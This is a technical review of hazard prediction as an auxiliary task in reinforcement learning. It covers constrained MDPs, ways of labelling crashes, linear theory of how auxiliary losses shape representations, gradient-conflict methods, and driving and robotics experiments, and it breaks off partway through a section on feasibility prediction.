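# Hazard Prediction as an Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning: Effects on Representations and Behaviour

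## What a hazard-prediction task is and what it might change

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. After the agent acts, its environment returns a number, the reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. In hazard prediction, the agent's neural network also learns to forecast an event that the designer wants to prevent, such as a collision or a fall, while the agent learns its main task. Researchers call this forecasting an auxiliary task when its errors help train the same network that chooses the actions.

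Hazard prediction is attractive as an extra task because it gives the network something to learn from at every step, whereas reward for driving well may arrive late and rarely. It does not guarantee that the agent will drive more safely or that its network will encode anything new.

### Rewards, costs and shared networks

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step t the environment is in some state s_t (the positions and speeds of all the cars, say), the agent chooses an action a_t, and the environment issues a reward r_t and moves to a new state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

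G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent keeps following its policy. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out these definitions and add that an agent often has no access to the full state. It gets an observation, such as a camera image, and has to work from that.

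Nothing in this frame singles out danger. A designer can attach a large negative reward to a crash, but then enough progress elsewhere can pay for one. The constrained MDP keeps separate books. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, define it with a cost function C, which equals 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and a limit β. The agent maximises expected return over only those policies whose expected total cost stays within the limit:

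J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · C(s_t) ] ≤ β

In their driving task, each collision has a cost of 1 and the limit β is also 1, so a policy that averages one collision per episode still satisfies the constraint. "Safe" in this literature often means within such a limit. The limit applies to the policy at the end of training, and an agent that starts without prior knowledge will almost certainly exceed it during training.

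The network has two kinds of part. An encoder turns the observation into a list of numbers, the representation. Small output layers called heads then read that list: one head produces action probabilities, another the value estimate, and a hazard head would produce the forecast. Training minimises a joint loss,

L = L_main + w·L_aux

where L_main measures how badly the agent does at its main task, L_aux measures the error of the forecast, and the weight w sets how much the forecast counts. To reduce L, the training procedure computes a gradient, the direction in which to nudge each parameter of the network. The hazard head's own parameters affect only L_aux and the policy head's only L_main. The encoder's parameters affect both, so the encoder moves along the sum of the two gradients, with the hazard gradient scaled by w. That sum is the whole mechanism. If the designer inserts a stop-gradient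 (a block that lets the hazard head read the representation without its errors flowing back), the hazard term drops out of the encoder's update. The head can still learn to forecast, but only from features that the main task happened to produce.

Choosing w takes some trial and error. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict how close an episode was to its end, and tried four weights on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. A weight of 1 made the agents learn the game less well and 0.25 made the runs more erratic, so they settled on 0.5. They used three random seeds per setting, so 0.5 is a rough guide at best. Sherstan, Kartal and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, found that the best weight also varied between scenarios within one 3D game. There is also no theoretical guarantee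 that any weight will help, which Echchahed and Castro list among the main drawbacks of auxiliary tasks.

### From hints to UNREAL

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 1990, Suddarth and Kergosien trained small neural networks to produce extra outputs, which they called hints and which were not needed after training. Kartal and colleagues report that in a minimal example, the extra output removed local minima, points where every small change to the network increases its error even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

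Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, proposed the general value function, which extends the ordinary value function to predict the sum of any chosen signal, not just reward. The designer specifies the policy to assume, the signal to add up, the condition for stopping, and a final amount to add at the stop. To predict how long a wheeled robot had before hitting something, they assumed a policy of always driving forward, added 1 per time step, stopped when the front proximity sensor passed a threshold, and added nothing at the end. The expected sum is then the expected number of steps to the obstacle, each lasting about 30 milliseconds. The robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting, and the system learned the forward-driving prediction from that mixture. Its predictions closely matched the observed times. A second prediction, of the time needed to stop, readjusted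 when the experimenters lifted the robot off carpet and suspended it in the air, and again when they placed it on a wooden floor.

These are hazard predictions, though not by that name, and Sutton and colleagues chose the questions with safety in mind. But each predictor had its own weights and used a fixed set of features, so learning to predict could not change any shared representation. The researchers only briefly suggested how an agent might use such predictions when acting.

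*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, a DeepMind agent that used prediction to shape its representation. UNREAL added three kinds of training to an existing agent that learned with the A3C algorithm. The first trained extra policies to change the pixels in different patches of the screen, and the second gave the value function more practice on stored experience. The third trained a reward predictor, a head that classified the next reward as positive, negative or zero from three recent frames. The reward predictor served only to shape the encoder.

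Each addition helped, and with all of them combined, the average score on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, rose from 54 to 87 per cent of an expert human's. The scores did not count dangerous events separately, but two levels penalised the agent for picking up lemons, and there predicting the "negative" class amounts to forecasting a hazard one step ahead. Jaderberg and colleagues also found that, on maze levels, training the network to reconstruct its input image sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than using no auxiliary loss. They suspected that the encoder was learning to represent irrelevant scenery.

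### Three ways to label the same crash

A hazard head needs targets to learn from, and the choice of target matters more than it may seem. Suppose a simulated car drives for six steps and hits a barrier at step 6, where it incurs a cost of 1. Three common recipes give these labels:

| Label | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard within 3 steps | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
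| Steps-to-cost | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted cost, factor 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The yes-or-no label produces a forecast that is easy to check, because about 30 per cent of the states to which the head assigns a 30 per cent chance should precede a collision within three steps. But the label omits how soon the collision will happen. Steps 3 and 5 carry the same label, although a driver at step 3 may still have room to brake and at step 5 probably has none. Also, nearly every label in a long, uneventful episode is "no", which leaves the head little to learn from.

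That imbalance is one reason Kartal and colleagues had their agent predict a graded measure of how close the episode was to ending instead of a yes-or-no flag. Their target is the step number divided by the average length of the last 100 episodes. This is a poor danger signal because wins and crashes both end episodes, and a network could match the target just by tracking elapsed time.

The steps-to-cost label restores the timing by counting the steps until the next unsafe state. Mani and colleagues, who train a separate network on this label, wait until an episode ends and then count back from the unsafe state. If the episode had no unsafe state, every state in it gets the same number, the length of a fixed look-ahead much shorter than the full episode. This convention is sensible, but it can mislabel states just before the time limit, which count as safe even though the episode ended before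 anyone could see what followed. The label also doesn't record how bad the unsafe state was or whether another came after it.

A single predicted number of steps to failure is misleading when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose half of all drives from a junction crash in two steps and half stay clear for the full ten-step look-ahead. The average is six steps, which describes neither kind of drive. Mani and colleagues therefore have their network output a probability for each range of steps, arguing that one number cannot express both how likely a failure is and how far off it is.

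The discounted label is the value function with cost in place of reward. It adds up repeated collisions, and a network can learn it without waiting for the end of the episode, because each entry equals the present cost plus 0.9 times the next entry. The drawback is that it combines probability and distance in one number. If the clear half of the drives from the junction never crash, the discounted cost there is half of 0.81, or about 0.41. A certain collision between eight and nine steps away gives the same number. The two situations call for different driving, and the yes-or-no label would distinguish them, giving 50 per cent for the first and zero for the second.

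All three labels depend on the policy driving the car. If the car had braked at step 4, steps 1 to 3 would have been labelled harmless. So as an agent learns to avoid crashes, its old data start to overstate the danger, and new examples of crashes become rare. Mani and colleagues train the predictor on experience from many past versions of the policy so that it doesn't fit only a narrow range of situations, but with some algorithms they discard the oldest experience.

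### Three claims that need different evidence

Papers on hazard prediction can report that the forecast is accurate, that the representation has changed, or that the agent behaves more safely, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

A test of accuracy compares the network's forecasts with what then happened, on drives it did not train on. The test needs a baseline, because if one state in a hundred precedes a collision, a head that always predicts "no collision" is right 99 per cent of the time. Horde's forecasts passed a demanding version of this test on a physical robot, although the robot had no learned representation for them to change and they did not affect how it drove.

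Testing whether hazard prediction changes the representation requires a second network for comparison. One trains the same agent with and without the hazard gradient, freezes both encoders, and measures what information a probe (a simple classifier trained on the frozen features) can extract from each. A low forecasting error in a single agent is not enough, because the main task may already have put the relevant information there. Sherstan and colleagues point out that an auxiliary task may lead the network to the representation it would have found anyway, only sooner, or to a different one. Faster learning is consistent with both possibilities, so it is not sufficient evidence either.

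Safer behaviour means that the agent encounters fewer hazards when it acts itself, but this count means little without a measure of task success. In a small grid world where water cells are deadly, Mani and colleagues trained a standard agent that learned to shuttle between two or three cells near its starting point. It avoided the water but did not reach the goal consistently. The timing of the count also matters, because an agent can have few accidents after training but thousands during it, or the reverse.

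None of these findings implies the next. An encoder may carry new information about hazards that the policy head does not use. A poor forecaster that predicts hazards everywhere may even reduce collisions by making the agent overly cautious.

### Four ways for a prediction to reach behaviour

How a hazard prediction can affect an agent depends on where the prediction is used. In the arrangement described so far, it is used only to compute an error that trains the shared encoder, which may give the policy better features. Sherstan and colleagues reserve the term "auxiliary task" for this case, in which the task's sole purpose is to supply extra gradients to the representation. The designer could delete the hazard head after training without changing the agent's behaviour.

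A designer can instead feed the forecast to the policy as an extra input, alongside the observation or the encoder's features. Mani and colleagues do this with their steps-to-cost network. The agent then needs the forecast whenever it acts, and errors in the forecast reach the policy directly.

A quantity can affect learning differently as an extra output than as an extra input. In *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* (1996), Caruana and de Sa trained small supervised networks, which had no actions to choose, to compute a function of the sum of two numbers, A and B, given in binary. They tested the same function of the difference, A − B, as an extra input and as an extra output, although it is almost uncorrelated with the target. The average error was 0.0648 without it, 0.0647 with it as an input, and 0.0631 with it as an output. The improvement from the extra output was small but statistically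 significant over 50 trials, and it arose because computing the difference also required the network to decode A and B. In a further test, they supplied noisy copies of A and B themselves. The copies worked better as inputs when there was little noise, but better as outputs when there was a lot, and noisy inputs could do harm. A learned hazard forecast is also noisy, especially early in training.

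The predicted hazard h can also be used in the reward, which becomes r − λ·h at each step, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent then loses reward for approaching danger as well as for reaching it. Here too, the designer can discard the predictor after training, but the agent has been optimising a different objective, which is enough to explain any change in its encoder.

Lastly, the prediction can directly influence which action the agent takes. Mani and colleagues describe two methods from 2020, by Bharadhwaj and colleagues and by Srinivasan and colleagues, that discard any action whose estimated likelihood of failure exceeds a threshold. Softer versions make risky actions less probable without ruling them out. The estimate usually comes from a safety critic, a network trained to estimate an action's future cost or probability of failure. Such a filter can make an agent safer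 without changing its policy network.

The distinction affects how the predictor can be trained. UNREAL's reward predictor only shaped features, so Jaderberg and colleagues could train it on equal numbers of rewarding and unrewarding moments, however rare the rewarding ones were, without biasing the policy. A hazard head could be trained on a similarly balanced sample of moments with and without crashes. It would then overestimate danger, which does little damage if the output is unused. If the output served as an input, a penalty or a filter, the agent would react to risks that are not there.

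Published descriptions often blur these distinctions. Mani and colleagues use "safety representation" for the output of their steps-to-cost network, a forecast that they append to the policy's input. This report treats that as an extra input rather than a change in what the policy's encoder has learned. Other designs could combine the two routes, with a hazard head that shapes the shared encoder and also passes its output to the policy. If such an agent crashes less, researchers can tell which connection is responsible only by comparing it with versions that each lack one of the two.

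## Theory: when an extra prediction alters a network and when it alters choices

Mathematical analysis can show whether gradients from hazard prediction change the features the encoder has learned by the end of training, and whether different features lead to different actions, though only for networks far simpler than those used to drive simulated cars. Most of this theory concerns auxiliary tasks in general, but several results apply to hazard prediction because a forecast of discounted cost has the same form as a value function.

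### What the features converge to

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analysed an agent that follows one fixed policy in an environment with a finite number of states. A matrix P holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state under that policy, and a vector R holds the expected reward in each state. The agent learns values by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves the estimate for a state towards the reward there plus γ times the estimate for the next state. If the agent simply keeps one number per state, with no network, and training is a continuous flow, the estimates V change at the rate

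dV/dt = R + γPV − V

and the error that remains at time t is

V_t − V^π = exp(−t(I − γP)) · (V_0 − V^π)

where V^π is the true value function and I is the identity matrix.

The second equation is easier to read when the error is split into eigenvectors of P. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers over the states that one average step of the policy multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue λ. Patterns with large eigenvalues, such as one that distinguishes one room of a building from another, persist as the agent moves. The error along each eigenvector shrinks at the rate 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.9, an error with λ = 1 still has 37 per cent of its size at time 10, while an error with λ = 0 has less than 0.01 per cent. Partway through training, the estimates therefore carry information about how the states connect, even if the environment contains no reward. Training on complete observed returns does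 not have this effect, because all parts of the error then shrink at the same rate.

With a network, the values become V = Φw, where Φ has one row per state and one column per feature, and w holds the weights of the value head. When Φ and w are trained together and reward is scarce, the head can fit the data by shrinking w almost to zero. The features then nearly stop changing, because their gradient contains w as a factor.

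Lyle and Rowland add a large number of extra heads, each with its own random starting weights, and keep those weights frozen. In the first version every head predicts the same value function. As the number of heads grows without limit, the features follow

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ + Rεᵀ

where ε is a vector of random numbers, one per feature. Each column of Φ now obeys the same equation as the table of values, with the reward scaled by a random factor, so each feature converges to a multiple of V^π. On the way there, the differences from that limit line up with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues. If there is no reward, every feature shrinks to zero.

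In a second version, each head predicts the discounted sum of its own randomly generated signal. The features then converge to (I − γP)⁻¹Z, where Z is a matrix of random numbers, and do not vanish when there is no reward. This result led Lyle and Rowland to test random prediction targets on Atari games with sparse rewards.

The derivation does not cover hazards, but it extends to them easily. If half of the heads predict discounted reward and half predict discounted cost, with C as the vector of expected costs, the features converge to mixtures of two functions, V^π and (I − γP)⁻¹C. Hazard prediction therefore changes the representation permanently, unless the second function is a multiple of the first. One plausible exception is an environment where the only reward is −1 for each crash. The two functions then differ only in sign, so the hazard heads contribute nothing new.

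When prediction heads use a range of discount factors, as in designs that forecast danger over several time spans, the features move as they would under a single discount factor equal to the average. Lyle and Rowland suggest initialising the heads for different tasks in orthogonal directions so that the tasks shape different parts of the representation.

Much of the argument depends on the weights being frozen. Lyle and Rowland also let the weights learn, in a small grid world of four connected rooms with 10 features and 20 heads. A feature at first resembled a smooth pattern with a large eigenvalue, as the theory predicts, but later converged to a jagged one with the most negative eigenvalue. The theory also needs far more heads than features, whereas a typical hazard-predicting agent has one hazard head and hundreds of features. It assumes that P has real eigenvalues of different sizes,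 though a weaker form of the result holds without this. It covers only targets that are value functions, such as a discounted cost. A count of steps to the next crash does not fit the equations as they stand.

### Self-prediction and reconstruction

*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar linear model to compare two common auxiliary tasks. In observation reconstruction, the network predicts the whole next observation. In latent self-prediction, it predicts the encoder's own features for the next state, with a stop-gradient on the target. The self-prediction loss would be zero if the encoder collapsed to the same features for every state, a problem that Tang, Guo and colleagues set out to explain in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The analysis avoids this collapse by assuming that the prediction layer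 learns much faster than the encoder.

In theory, reconstruction does better than self-prediction when each is the encoder's only training signal. Its k features converge to the top k singular vectors of the transition matrix P, which give the best k-dimensional approximation of P. Self-prediction's features tend towards the top k eigenvectors. The two sets are the same if P is symmetric, but where they differ, the singular vectors are the safer choice for an agent that does not yet know the reward.

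Adding value learning reverses the ranking, favouring self-prediction over reconstruction. If the reward is a combination of at most k eigenvectors, features that span those eigenvectors can represent the value function exactly. The self-prediction loss has no gradient at these features, because the features of one state are enough to predict those of the next. Training on self-prediction and values together therefore has at least one resting point with exact values. Reconstruction alone has resting points only at the top singular vectors. If the reward depends on anything outside them, adding value learning to reconstruction gives no resting point with exact values. For self-prediction, Voelcker and colleagues prove only that a good resting point exists, and leave open whether training would stay there.

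In this respect, a hazard head is more like reconstruction. The designer chooses its target in advance, and the features that best predict that target may not be the ones the value function requires.

Voelcker and colleagues also model distraction as two parallel processes that don't affect each other, only one of which carries reward. If the unrewarded process changes more slowly, its patterns can fill all of the top k eigenvectors. The best reward estimate from those features is then the average reward in every state. A hazard that carries no reward would count as a distraction under this definition, so long as it never affects the agent's movements. An obstacle that stops the car does affect them, so it would not count.

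Experiments on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, tested whether the conclusions hold for neural networks, using 30 random seeds per setting. As an auxiliary task, self-prediction beat reconstruction in three of the five games. Without value learning, self-prediction failed to learn useful features in several games, and reconstruction did significantly better. Both findings agree with the theory. The exception was Seaquest, the game with the sparsest rewards, where reconstruction worked much better alone than alongside value learning.

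The benefit of self-prediction varies in other work too. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that it was crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and conjectures that it preserves information when the reward is uninformative. In *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal and colleagues (2024) relate two forms of self-prediction to modified value functions. They attribute the mixed results to the mismatch between these modified value functions and the true ones.

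### An illustration with two inputs

A small calculation shows how a hazard task competes with a value function for space in the encoder. It is an illustration and not a result from the literature. Let x₁ be proximity to the goal and x₂ proximity to a hazard, two independent inputs with mean zero and variance one. The true value is a·x₁ + b·x₂, the auxiliary target is x₂, and the auxiliary loss has weight w. The encoder produces a single feature,

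z = x₁·cos θ + x₂·sin θ

and each head multiplies z by whatever number gives the smallest mean squared error. The joint loss is then

L(θ) = a² + b² − (a·cos θ + b·sin θ)² + w·cos²θ

The feature's hazard share is sin²θ, which also equals the fraction of the variance in x₂ that a linear probe could recover from z.

In the first case, the value depends only on the goal (a = 1, b = 0), and the loss reduces to 1 − (1 − w)·cos²θ. For any w below 1, the minimum is at cos²θ = 1, so the feature carries no information about the hazard, just as it would with no hazard task. For any w above 1, the minimum jumps to cos²θ = 0, which gives the agent a perfect forecast of the hazard but no information about the goal.

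If approaching the hazard lowers the value, say b = −0.5, the transition is gradual.

| Encoder | Value | Weight w | Hazard share | Value variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | x₁ | below 1 | 0% | 100% |
| One feature | x₁ | above 1 | 100% | 0% |
| One feature | x₁ − 0.5·x₂ | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| One feature | x₁ − 0.5·x₂ | 0.5 | about 38% | about 96% |

With b = −0.5 and w = 0.5, a probe would show that the representation carries nearly twice as much hazard information as before, but the value estimate has become slightly worse. It is now proportional to x₁ − 0.78·x₂, so an agent that ranked states by it would give up 0.78 units of goal proximity to be one unit further from the hazard. It should give up only 0.5, so the hazard task has made the agent more cautious than its objective warrants.

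That caution comes from the sign of b, not from the hazard task, whose target x₂ doesn't specify whether the predicted quantity is good or bad. If b were +0.5, as in a stunt game that rewards driving close to the barriers, the same auxiliary task with the same weight would make the agent overrate closeness by the same factor.

With two features, the conflict disappears because the encoder can pass on both inputs. The value head can then represent the value exactly with or without the hazard task. If b = 0, the value head needs only x₁, so hazard training may be the only reason the encoder carries x₂. A probe would then detect a difference between the trained networks, although the agents rank every state identically and make the same choices.

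### Why the hazard needs a price

In general, as in the two-feature case, the auxiliary loss does not affect which policy is optimal, so better hazard knowledge can change the optimal policy only if hazards affect the return or count against a cost limit.

Suppose a car can reach its destination in 10 steps over a wet road, where it scrapes the barrier with probability 0.2 and drives on, or in 14 steps over a dry one. The reward is −1 per step, without discounting. The wet route returns −10 and the dry route −14, so the wet route is better, even if the agent predicts the scrape perfectly. If each scrape also subtracts 25 from the reward, the wet route returns −15 on average, and the dry route is better. In a constrained MDP with a limit of 0.1 expected scrapes per trip and no scrape penalty in the reward, the optimal policy takes each route with probability 0.5.

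The penalty for a hazard need not be explicit. If a crash ends the episode, the agent loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards, which may be reason enough to avoid crashing. But a designer can also remove a penalty without noticing. Lyle and Rowland removed one deliberately for one of their tests, a version of Pong in which the agent receives 1 for scoring and 0, instead of −1, for conceding. They note that the agent can no longer learn to avoid losing points as such, only to score.

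Real agents rarely reach an optimal policy, so an auxiliary task can still help them. The illustration above excluded most of the possible benefits because it assumed unlimited data and a training procedure that always finds the best feature. When crashes are severe but rare, the encoder may learn what precedes a crash sooner with a hazard head than from reward alone, which may reduce the number of crashes during training.

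The effect of an extra prediction is less clear when a network has limited capacity. Echchahed and Castro describe a trade-off in which a representation with too much information slows learning, while one with too little rules out the optimal policy. In the illustration, the second task could only take capacity away from predicting the value. In practice, training on the main task alone may not make the best use of a small network, so a second task could help. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* reports that predictive tasks improved and stabilised learning, particularly in networks with limited resources.

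An auxiliary task may also help features generalise to unfamiliar states or to policies the agent adopts later. Lyle and Rowland tested generalisation to later policies without neural networks, on a chain of 30 states with a reward at each end. They computed features from each policy in a sequence of improving policies, then measured how closely those features could represent the other policies' value functions. The features that random prediction targets favour in theory generally transferred better than random features or the leading eigenvectors, though the fit declined as the policies grew further apart. When the current value function was added to the features, the eigenvectors represented the next policy's values better. These tests measure only how well features can represent values, so they do not show that an agent would act more safely.

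### When gradients conflict

Even a useful auxiliary task can hinder the main one at some stages of training. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, illustrate this with one shared parameter θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20 the gradients are −60 and −40, so increasing θ reduces both losses. At θ = 5 they are −10 and +10, so a step that reduces one loss increases the other, and a fixed auxiliary weight that helps the main task at θ = −20 hinders it here.

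Du and colleagues compare the main and auxiliary gradients at every update, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In the simpler version, the shared parameters receive the sum of the two gradients if the cosine is zero or positive, and only the main gradient otherwise. Another version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine, with negative cosines set to zero. The auxiliary head keeps learning in either case. They prove that, with small enough steps, training converges to a local minimum of the main loss, but not that it converges faster than training on the main loss alone, and they give examples in which it is slower.

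In the two-input illustration, the two gradients with respect to θ are always opposed if the value depends only on the goal. A hazard weight of 0.5 then halves the speed at which the feature turns towards the goal, and the rule would block the hazard gradient throughout. If b = −0.5, the gradients agree while the feature turns from pure goal proximity towards the correct mixture. They conflict past that point, so the rule would stop the feature at a hazard share of 20 per cent instead of 38. This makes the value estimate exact again, but the feature loses the additional hazard information. That is a good outcome if the forecast serves only to train the encoder, but a designer who also wants to use the forecast to filter actions might prefer to keep the extra information.

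Du and colleagues tested the method with auxiliary losses that trained an agent to copy a teacher's actions, not to predict events. In one experiment, a teacher learned to collect rewards of 5 and 10 in a grid world, and the student then acted in the same world with the larger rewards removed. Copying the teacher helped at first but later misled the student. Across 1,000 such worlds, an agent with no teacher scored slightly above 1 point after 10,000 training steps. Adding the teacher's gradient throughout gave about 1 point, and adding it only when it agreed with the main task's gradient gave about 3. When the teacher was perfect for the task, however, adding its gradient throughout worked better, because noise in the gradients sometimes made the rule reject useful teacher gradients.

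Noise could be a particular problem for hazard prediction. Most batches of experience contain no crash, so the main gradient from those batches may not reflect the penalty for a crash. The rule could then block the hazard gradient even though the hazard matters to the objective. Du and colleagues suggest averaging the cosine over time, which would help if crashes are not too rare. They also acknowledge the deeper limitation that the cosine describes only the current step. The rule would therefore discard an update that makes the main loss worse now but might build features that improve it later.

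### Where the linear theory stops applying

Both linear analyses hold the policy fixed, but reinforcement learning changes it, and P and the value function change with it. If the agent learns never to crash, the expected cost under its policy becomes zero in every state it visits. In Lyle and Rowland's equations, the hazard heads' features should then fade, because a zero cost provides no signal to sustain them. This follows from the model and has not been observed, and an agent that keeps training on old crashes might avoid it. But it suggests that a probe could find less hazard information in a safe, fully trained agent than in the same agent earlier in training.

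The models also leave out much of how deep networks learn. Lyle and Rowland give each state its own row of features, so learning about one state does not directly alter the features of another. In a deep encoder, all states share the same parameters, so learning from one crash can affect predictions in similar-looking situations, correctly or not. The models also weight all states equally, although a real agent sees some far more often than others. Finally, they omit capacity loss, which Lyle (2022) describes in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* as networks becoming less able to fit new targets as training goes on. Capacity loss has no counterpart in a linear model with fixed targets, so such a model cannot show whether a hazard head would reduce it or make it worse.

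Some of the theory's predictions have failed in small networks. According to the linear analysis, scrambling the observations with an invertible matrix should impair reconstruction but have essentially no effect on self-prediction or TD learning. When Voelcker and colleagues did this to the MinAtar games, all the agents performed much worse, and the one with no auxiliary task seemed to decline most. They also appended two copies of an unrelated game, played at random, to each observation. This prevented learning in several cases, and self-prediction had no clear advantage, although in theory it should have one when observations contain distractions.

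## Experiments in which hazard prediction trains the policy's own encoder

The most direct test would be to train two agents that differ only in whether the gradient from hazard prediction reaches the encoder, then count each agent's accidents and successes. Few experiments come close to this design. The best evidence comes from simulated robots trained under a cost limit, which earned more reward at about the same cost when they also learned to predict hazards. Other studies measured only reward, changed the policy's inputs at the same time, or trained an encoder that the policy never used.

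### Predicting the end of an episode

Kartal and colleagues added terminal prediction to A3C, an algorithm in which several copies of an agent play in parallel and send their gradients to one shared network. They changed the network only by adding an output head for this prediction. For six Atari games and BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, the heads shared four convolutional layers and a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. They trained each agent with three random seeds and compared it with plain A3C.

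Terminal prediction raised the reward in Q\*bert, CrazyClimber and BipedalWalker and made little difference in the other games. It helped most in a small version of Pommerman, a game in which two players try to blow each other up. A bomb explodes ten steps after a player places it, and the only reward comes at the end of the game. Learning agents often kill themselves with their own bombs, and many learn never to place one, which is safe but makes it hard to win. Against an opponent that stood still, plain A3C needed almost a million episodes to learn to win, and the agent with terminal prediction learned much faster. Against a scripted opponent, the agent with terminal prediction again learned faster than plain A3C and reached a higher average reward.

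None of this measures safety, and in Pommerman the label is as high just before a suicide as just before a win. Kartal and colleagues did not report suicides separately, so the higher reward could reflect fewer suicides, more kills or both. As future work on safe exploration, they proposed combining the forecast with the value estimate to tell good endings from bad ones. A state close to the end is probably a win if its value is high and a dead end if its value is low.

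It is also unclear whether the agent benefited from knowing when the episode would end. In the first version of the method, Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2018, *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL*) divided the step number by the true length of the episode. They later switched to the average length of recent episodes, partly because this made labels available before the episode was over, and reported that the true length had brought no significant improvement. A label that ignores when the current episode will end therefore seems to work about as well as one based on its true length. The Pommerman network had no recurrent layer and could not count steps, so it presumably had to estimate progress from the board, for example from how many wooden blocks were left. Features that track progress may well help an agent play the game, even though they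 don't represent danger.

### Forecasting where other cars will go

Kargar and Kyrki (2021), in *Increasing the Efficiency of Policy Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an encoder to predict the future positions of nearby vehicles, which is closer to predicting a hazard. Its input is a stack of small bird's-eye images showing the road, the planned route, the traffic lights, and the present and past positions of all vehicles. The encoder compresses these into 20 numbers, which three heads turn back into images. One head redraws the scene, and the other two draw the paths of the car itself and of the other vehicles over the next two seconds. The loss gave the forecast of other vehicles 50 times the weight of either of the other two images.

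The training data were about 200,000 frames from the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, and the forecasts shaped the encoder during this stage. Kargar and Kyrki then froze the encoder, so reward never changed it, and trained a small policy network on its output using DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate.

The policy also received a 21st number, a hazard signal that compares the planned route with the forecast paths of the other vehicles, pixel by pixel:

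h = −½ · Σ (route_i − pred_i)² + constant

The signal h is meant to be high when other vehicles are about to cross the route, but every pixel that is filled in on only one of the two images lowers it, even where another car is driving harmlessly off the route. Suppose the route covers 100 pixels. Ignoring the constant, h is −50 on an empty road. If other cars are expected to cover 60 pixels, 10 of them on the route, h falls to −70, so a road with a possible collision gets a lower hazard score than an empty one. This makes h an unreliable measure of danger, although the policy can compensate to some extent because it also has the 20 encoded numbers.

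Kargar and Kyrki tested the heads and the hazard signal separately, with five seeds, at a roundabout and a five-way intersection. The agent could not solve the task with an encoder trained only to reconstruct the scene. Adding the head for the car's own path helped somewhat, adding the head for other vehicles' paths instead helped much more, and using both was better still. These gains came through the encoder alone. Also giving the policy the hazard signal produced the highest reward. But for this comparison they report only the mean reward, which combines a penalty of 200 for a collision with terms for speed, lane keeping and comfort.

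The crash counts come from a separate test of the complete method, in which the policy controlled only the speed and a conventional controller steered. The test was set up this way because the complete method reached its destination at the roundabout in only about 5 per cent of episodes when the policy controlled both. The results below are from three runs of 100 episodes each, with 100 cars in the town.

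| | Scene reconstruction only | Three heads and hazard signal |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout: crashes | 41% | 18.6% |
| Roundabout: destination reached | 52% | 79.7% |
| Five-way intersection: crashes | 40% | 22.4% |
| Five-way intersection: destination reached | 59.4% | 75.7% |

The agent crashed about half as often and reached its destination more often, so it was not avoiding crashes simply by staying still. This is good evidence of safer behaviour, but the test did not include a version with three heads but no hazard signal, so the fall in crashes could come from the encoder, the extra input or both.

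Some of the extra information the encoder learns is not about hazards. The head that predicts the car's own path learns what the autopilot would do next, which is a kind of imitation. Kargar and Kyrki credit that head with another result at the intersection, where the complete method ran red lights at a rate of 21 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for the agent whose encoder only reconstructed the scene.

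### Predicting cost under a safety limit

The closest thing to a controlled test is an experiment by Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents are simulated point robots and cars that have to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while keeping the total cost under a limit. The encoder learns from two losses. One trains it to predict its own features several steps ahead, and the other trains a head to predict a hazard score, which Cen and colleagues call feasibility:

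F(s, a) = E[ max over t of γ^t · c_t ]

Here c_t is 1 if the agent is in an unsafe situation t steps from now and 0 otherwise. If an episode contains a single crash, F equals the discounted cost. The two differ when costs repeat. Suppose a robot spends ten steps in a hazardous area at a cost of 1 per step, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The discounted cost is about 6.5 when the robot enters, falls to 1 at its last step inside, and is 0 after it leaves. F is 1 the whole time the robot is inside and 0 after it leaves. Cen and colleagues prove that, along any single trajectory, F changes by no more per step on average than the discounted cost does, and they argue that this makes F easier to learn. As γ approaches 1, F becomes the probability that the agent will ever incur a cost.

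The head learns F from one-step targets. The target is 1 if the current step has a cost, and otherwise γ times the forecast for the next state. Like Mani and colleagues' steps-to-cost network, the head outputs a probability for each of several ranges instead of a single number.

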